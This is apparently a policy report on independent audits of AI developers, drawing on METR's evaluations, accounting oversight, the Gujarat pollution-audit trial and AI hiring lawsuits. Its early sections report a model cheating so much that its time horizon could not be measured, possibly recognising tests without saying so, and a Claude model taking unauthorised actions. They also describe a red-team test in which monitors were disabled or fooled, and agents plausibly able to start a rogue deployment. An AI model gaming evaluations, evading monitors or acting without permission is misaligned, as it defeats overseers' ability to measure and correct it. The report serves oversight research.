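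Early tests measured what a model could do. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" and had an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating.

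Cheating became a larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire on risk. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so its access did not produce a reliable estimate, which fits the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

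METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It was also reassured by the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Auditors cannot tell from the model's outputs and written reasoning whether it was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without saying so.

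OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### Reviews of companies' own risk reports

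In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or help bring about a later catastrophe. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from these passages, although part of one could have been published with little downside.

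METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic's evidence was weaker than the report suggested, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. It also objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's abilities was a small staff survey.

That survey came up again in the next review, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how the company reached that result. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have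 given the same answer.

Five of the surveyed employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, to clarify what they meant, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR learned this last detail only from private correspondence. Someone with only black-box access to the model could not have discovered any of these faults in the survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

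### Working inside the companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about the industry, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy. The main finding, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

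One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model would probably have to plan such an attack in its written reasoning, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The researcher needed access to the company's systems to run this test and could not have done it through prompts alone.

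*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's longest published review of a single company, an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

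The five 2026 projects differed considerably in their terms.

| METR's project | When | Access | Control over publication | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 | First version of the report dated February 11; review published March 12 | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic could veto the review | Risk very low but not negligible; some arguments weak |
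| Rogue agents at four companies | February to March | Internal models and information on their use | Private report for each company, plus a public one | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one |
| Anthropic's February report on automated research | March 6 to April 27 | Non-public supplement, survey questions, correspondence | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | Risk very low, but the company's evidence inadequate |
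| GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Published June 26 | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the post | No robust measurement; full automation of AI research judged out of reach |
| Speed of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks, August to October | Internal data on models, computing and staff; about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | Progress about twice as fast as before |

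Access is still widening, though unevenly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

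### Government testers

Government testers also rely largely on access that developers grant voluntarily. In late 2024, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and reported publicly that known tricks could get past most of the safeguards they tried. In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. Together they could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Testers with early access and direct contact with the engineers can evidently get faults fixed quickly.

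The UK AI Security Institute repeats similar tests on many models, which shows trends that a single review would miss. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups cybersecurity tasks into four levels, from non-expert to expert, and tracks simplified versions of tasks such as a model copying itself to other computers. The institute also publishes some findings that embarrass developers, as it did in August 2026 when a Claude model took unauthorised actions during its tests. Neither agency's tests amount to an audit of how a company is run, because they evaluate models.

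### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run it without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and details of tests for dangerous capabilities could help someone build a weapon. Each concern calls for a different remedy.

Casper and colleagues suggest preventing theft of the parameters by letting auditors run white-box methods through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. The auditor could request a gradient or a retraining run without receiving a copy of the parameters. Another option is to give the auditor a mock model to develop tests on, and then run the finished tests on the real one.

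Such an interface has to restrict access to the model's internal signals as well as its parameters. A signal passing between two artificial neurons is multiplied by a parameter, so if the auditor can see that a signal of 2 became 6, the parameter must be 3. Enough of these observations would reveal much of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for resolving disputes over particular requests, so that the developer can object to a request but can't decide the outcome alone.

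Auditors can also work on the company's machines at its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities, whose secrets are at least as dangerous as those of AI companies. On-site work is expensive, but it gives auditors more freedom than working through an interface. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors shows that an AI company can accommodate it.

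Trade secrets are harder to contain because auditors remember them after the audit ends. Financial auditors face the same problem and handle it with confidentiality contracts, training and penalties. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is a fair point about any single auditor, but an evaluator that works with four rivals holds all their secrets, which makes it an attractive target for spies.

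METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one evaluator's precautions. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on it can see its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has a SOC 2 type 1 report, which covers only the design of its controls.

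These measures make it reasonably safe for an auditor to see confidential evidence, but they don't let anyone else see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of research speed, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, because rivals racing to copy the methods could make everyone less safe. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take much of the analysis on trust.

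Rules on publication can reduce how much readers have to take on trust. METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, a clear improvement on the vetoes of the spring. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and be open about their access, and for companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. If a second team saw the same secret evidence and made its own estimate of the speed-up, readers could compare it with METR's figure without Anthropic having to reveal its methods.

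## What makes an auditor independent, and who checks the auditors?

An evaluator with full editorial control can still go easy on a company if it wants another contract from them. Accountants have long had this problem, and the United States introduced outside inspection of their work only after Enron collapsed in 2001. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors became far more honest once factories could no longer choose them. Frontier AI developers still choose their own auditors, and nobody inspects those auditors' work.

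### How an auditor comes to depend on a client

Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool pays an audit firm $40,000 a year for a bias audit and another $20,000 a year for advice. If the firm expects to keep the client for five years, the relationship is worth $300,000. A failing report puts that income at risk, because the vendor can hire another firm the next year.

A firm that cared only about money would compare that loss with the expected penalty for lying. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $6 million to make lying unprofitable on average, but at a 50% chance it only has to exceed $600,000. Most auditors are more honest than this, but the calculation shows why heavy penalties achieve little when nobody checks the work.

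Most of the pressure on an auditor's independence is subtle. A firm that advised a vendor on its bias test would be judging its own advice if it later audited that test. The company being audited can also narrow the scope, as OpenAI did when it asked outside reviewers to analyse only one week of the Hugging Face attack.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs developers to keep giving it access to their models. An organisation that exists to study the newest models therefore has a reason to avoid offending the companies that build them. An auditor's staff may also hope to work for the company they audit, especially if it pays better.

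### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Almost all of these pressures were present at Enron, a Texas energy company. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive but noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep the client. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

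Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

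The accounting profession checked auditors by having the large firms review one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a favourable report.

Congress replaced this arrangement for auditors of public companies in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the audit firms.

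A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a public company. PCAOB inspectors examine the firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They select audits, read the working papers, and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. If they find serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine the firm or the individual accountant and bar either from auditing public companies. The PCAOB also writes the auditing standards, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SEC rules restrict the relationships between auditors and their clients. Frontier AI audits have few equivalent safeguards.

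| Source of pressure | Auditors of American public companies | Auditors of frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Independent directors choose the auditor; the company still pays | The company chooses, under both the White House Accord and the Illinois law |
| The auditor sells advice | The law bans nine kinds of service, including bookkeeping and internal auditing | The accord has no rule; Illinois and California restrict conflicts of interest |
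| The client narrows the scope | Auditing standards set the minimum work behind an opinion | Illinois law sets the subjects from 2028; otherwise the contract does |
| The client controls access | Executives may not mislead or pressure the auditor, who can refuse to give an opinion | Mostly a matter of contract |
| The client hires the auditor's staff | A firm must wait a year if a member of its audit team takes a top finance job at the client | California will bar job talks during an audit |
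| Nobody checks the auditor | The PCAOB inspects and disciplines | No inspector yet |

Inspection has not made financial audits reliable. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported opinion may also still be correct. But without inspections, the public would not know about these failures.

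The inspectors also needed checking. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and they helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. Jay Clayton chaired the SEC at the time and, according to Stan, now chairs the White House task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the AI companies.

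Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company under audit still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, so they tested such a reform.

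### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The original rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

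But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors charged about $480 on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost around $800, so some were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

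- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the measurement sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

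Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but according to the re-checks, 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks put only 19% there. A reading just under the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

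The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at the factories under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

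The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts and many were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator was much more likely to impose severe penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from honest audits. When a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

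The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per factory, against costs of $1,300. They caution that two years may be too short to see whether the re-checkers would start colluding with the auditors.

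Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed fee. Factories paid nothing in the trial, but a factory that cannot choose its auditor or negotiate the fee still has little influence over the result.

### What carries over to AI

The same firms behaved differently under different incentives, which is the finding most relevant to AI. An AI auditor's code of ethics or reputation may therefore matter less than who chooses the auditor and whether anyone repeats its tests.

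The design would suit audits of hiring tools quite well. New York City could assign auditors to employers at random, charge a fixed fee, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. That would quickly expose an audit based on randomly generated scores. The design would not help with employers that never publish an audit. Gujarat had the same problem. About three in ten factories in the trial filed no report in a given year, and the new rules did not change that.

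Audits of frontier developers are harder to re-check. In Gujarat, a re-checker measured the same chemicals as the auditor, at the same outlet and with the same technique, then compared the two numbers. An auditor who concludes that a model's risk of sabotage is "very low" is making a judgement, and a second competent team might honestly disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker could encourage auditors to drop an unusual finding that the second team might miss. It would be safer to tie pay or discipline to the factual parts of the work, such as whether the auditor ran the reported tests on the stated version of the model. The developer would have to preserve that version for the second team.

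Spot checks also work less well when audits are rare. If each audit has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who does 15 audits a year has about a 4% chance of escaping all re-checks, while one who does two has a 64% chance. There are so few frontier developers that an oversight body could instead re-check part of every audit.

Random assignment also assumes that auditors are more or less interchangeable and can learn the job quickly. A Gujarat auditor needed about a day per visit, while METR spent 11 weeks on its study of research speed at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A non-renewable three-year term might suit AI, so that the auditor has nothing to gain from pleasing the developer. Developers would reasonably worry about giving an outsider access to their most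 valuable secrets, so the rules could let them reject one candidate on security grounds but not pick the replacement.

The factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one in ten of them. By contrast, even an honest audit under the White House Accord goes to a committee of the company's own board.

### Who should assign and pay AI auditors?

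The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an arrangement for AI that resembles both Gujarat's and the PCAOB's. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI audit firms directly. The clearinghouse would accredit firms that met minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies, use the money to support new and existing audit firms, and assign an auditor to each audit.

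The proposal gives the audits to private firms partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions, which the Federation of American Scientists says have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. The clearinghouse could face the same pressure. Even the PCAOB is vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped that part. Fixing fees in law and publishing the method for assigning auditors would help protect the clearinghouse, because officials would find it harder to steer a lenient auditor to a favoured company.

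Opt-in fees are the clearinghouse's weaker point. A company that expects a bad report can stay out, much as New York employers with bad ratios can leave their audits unpublished. Even members would keep some influence. If six developers each paid $10 million a year, any one of them could cut the budget by a sixth by leaving. This would still be better than the present arrangement, because the threat of lost funding would fall on the clearinghouse and not on the auditor writing the report. Compulsory fees, like those that fund the PCAOB, would remove that threat.

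A neutral auditor can also examine the wrong thing. CDT warns that a badly designed auditing system could overlook the most important sources of risk or the harms that affect people most. For example, an honest, randomly assigned auditor who checks only a vendor's procedures can miss a bad product. The clearinghouse would therefore need to set the scope of audits as well as assign them, and to consult people other than developers and auditors when setting that scope.

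CDT also describes rival designs, including a single independent or semi-independent testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in the companies. A single body would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would have no competitor to point out its mistakes. Embedded evaluators see the most, but they depend on the company's continued cooperation.

Public money can also replace fees from the auditee, and it already pays for the government testers in Britain and the United States. Donations can work too, but they raise questions about the donors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, yet critics have singled out people there for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much AI safety research.

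Developers could also inspect one another. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, and that some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. Rivals would have the right skills and a strong motive to find faults. But they would also learn each other's trade secrets, and might agree to be lenient with each other, as critics suspected accountants of doing in their old peer reviews.

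Peer inspection has worked better in nuclear power. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and the grade affects the plant's insurance premium. Most operators did not compete for the same customers, and all feared that another accident anywhere could shut down the industry. A government regulator also inspected the plants. AI developers share some of the operators' fear but compete much more directly, so peer inspection would probably work better for narrow subjects such as preventing the theft of models.

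### What the audit firms want from the accord

Companies that sell audits are among the most vocal critics of the White House Accord. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that it doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and an independent review of each assessor's quality.

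A-LIGN, a competitor of Schellman, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). It argues that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Such rules could also shut out both firms' cheaper or newer rivals, but the argument about undercutting is sound. In Gujarat, an honest auditor who charged $800 had to compete with others who charged $480 and skipped some of the measurements, and the factories had no reason to pay more. Minimum standards would help, provided someone checks that auditors meet them. Certification alone did not prevent the skipped measurements in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified.

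Desai's list would leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and readers cannot easily judge how much it affected the result. The Gujarat trial suggests that letting developers choose and pay their auditors is the part most worth changing, though audit firms perhaps can't be expected to campaign against a system in which they can win clients.

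### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees can safely say. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of the violations.

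The researchers disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

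Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, says the researchers were involved in the Hugging Face investigation and that OpenAI also responded with an internal memo. METR had published its report on the attack in late August, so the dismissals could not have changed its findings. OpenAI has kept working with METR, and the two signed a new agreement in November.

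Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company may fairly dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to a trusted evaluator. But the researchers also wrote that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, the next evaluator will hear less from staff, because employees who are unsure whether they are allowed to answer will find it safer to say nothing. The evaluator will probably not know what it has missed.

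The law gives limited help to employees who report AI risks. California's 2025 frontier law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators among those recipients. The whistleblower rule in California's new law on AI auditors restrains the auditors, not the companies they audit.

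Companies and auditors could prevent many such disputes by agreeing on written rules before the work starts. The rules would list the subjects staff may discuss, allow the auditor to interview them without a manager present, and require the company to refer any alleged breach to someone outside it before punishing anyone. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

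### Too few people who know both fields

Few people understand both auditing and machine learning. NTIA's *ecosystem requirements*, part of a 2024 report on AI accountability, quotes a description of a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible AI experts and their supply. NTIA recommended more investment in training, including in applied statistics.

Machine-learning specialists and auditors each catch problems that the other misses. Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool hands over 1,200 test applications and the tool does very well on them. A machine-learning specialist might suspect that the same applications were in the training data, and know how to test for it. An experienced auditor might ask why the vendor picked the sample itself, and why the logs for March are missing. Either working alone could sign a report that the other would reject. Desai makes the same point,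 and adds that belonging to either profession does not qualify someone to assess every part of an AI system.

An audit team can divide the necessary expertise among its members. Gujarat requires each four-member audit team to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members must have a year's experience. An AI regulator could set a similar rule, which would be quicker than waiting for universities to produce people with both skills. The team's leader would still have to know enough about each field to notice when the specialists' findings conflict.

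Even existing evaluators may not have all the necessary skills. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Syphard also has a commercial interest here, because Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients.

The shortage also makes independence harder. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Some White House officials and AI executives still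 consider the existing groups too close to the top companies.

Barring everyone with such ties would greatly shrink the pool of qualified auditors, but a narrower rule might shrink it only slightly. If 100 people outside the companies were qualified to lead a frontier audit, and 40 of them had left one of six developers within the past two years, excluding all 40 would leave 60 candidates. Barring each person only from auditing their own former employer would leave about 93 for an average audit. The same rule could cover auditors with close relatives on the company's payroll or board. It would not deal with auditors who hope to work for the company later, which calls for a waiting period after the audit, like the one California dropped from its bill.

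## Who is liable when an audited system causes harm?

A regulator can remove a careless auditor from its register, but the people the audit failed to protect have to sue to be compensated. The company that used the system is usually the easiest to sue, and a pending American case may extend liability to developers. An auditor is rarely liable to strangers who lose money because of its mistake, but it is more likely to be liable when someone is physically hurt. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held an AI auditor liable, so the best guide is a century of cases about accountants, inspectors and certifiers.

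### An audit that missed the fault

Suppose the vendor of the CV-scoring tool pays an audit firm $40,000 to compare the tool's results by sex, race and age. The firm overlooks the age column in the vendor's spreadsheet, checks only sex and race, and reports that it found no significant disparities. An employer reads the report, buys the tool and uses it on 10,000 applicants. The tool favours people who left education recently. It selects 30% of the 6,000 applicants under 40 for interview, but 18% of the 4,000 who are 40 or older. The older group's selection rate is 0.6 times the younger group's, and comparing the results in the vendor's spreadsheet by age would have shown the same gap.

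At equal rates, the older applicants would have had 480 more interviews. If one interview in ten leads to a job, they missed out on 48 jobs. At $20,000 per lost job, their total loss is $960,000. But nobody can tell which 48 people would have been hired, and the average loss is only $240 per applicant, so few of them would sue alone.

### The employer

The applicants' most direct claim is against the employer, under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. They would allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. They must identify the practice and show that it caused the disproportionate harm. The employer can then avoid liability by proving that the tool relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The clean audit report does not defeat the claim by itself, because the applicants do not have to show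 that the employer was careless.

Applicants often don't know that software scored them, and experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) give this as one reason there are few lawsuits. Some federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

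Job applicants can expect little help from federal agencies. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, as Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent*. But the order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue on their own. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain likely targets even if vendors face more scrutiny, because employers make most of the final decisions.

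### The vendor, and Mobley v. Workday

The vendor will probably answer that it only supplied software. The main test of that argument is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform and got none of them. Rejections often arrived within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

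In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. According to Law and the Workplace, she distinguished this from a company that sells spreadsheet software, which is not an agent just because an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter people unfairly. The CV vendor is closer to Workday because its tool scores the applicants.

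A vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor, not the employer's agent, because an agent normally acts under someone else's control and an employer cannot inspect or direct the workings of a proprietary model. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if unused, and that employers can switch features off, override a rejection or end the contract. Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. That argument is strongest where recruiters read every application and weakest where they never open the files of low scorers.

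Lin's most recent major ruling, on June 22, 2026, widened the case. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, California's employment discrimination law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. The plaintiffs can use that law even if they live and apply for jobs outside California, because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was the employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

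In July, the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court did not find in any of these rulings that the software discriminated. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only job qualifications.

The plaintiffs' main obstacle now is evidence. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection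 or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The data is missing partly because of how such software is sold. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from customers. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. An independent audit that included ages and recorded which features were turned on could have helped whichever side was right.

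### What the auditor owes to people who did not hire it

The vendor hired the audit firm and can sue it for breach of contract, because the firm promised a comparison by age and did not make one. The employer and the applicants have no contract with the firm. They would have to sue for negligence or misrepresentation, and courts have long restricted such claims when the only loss is money.

The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accountants at Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million. But the importer was insolvent, and its accounts included about $700,000 in customer debts that did not exist. The accountants supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show it to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, relied on it and lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo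 rejected the negligence claim because he feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed a claim for fraud, which could succeed if the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified.

New York courts later accepted some claims by outsiders, but only if the accountant knew that a particular person would rely on the report for a particular purpose and had some dealings with that person. If the auditor in the hiring case had never heard of the employer, the employer's claim would fail this test.

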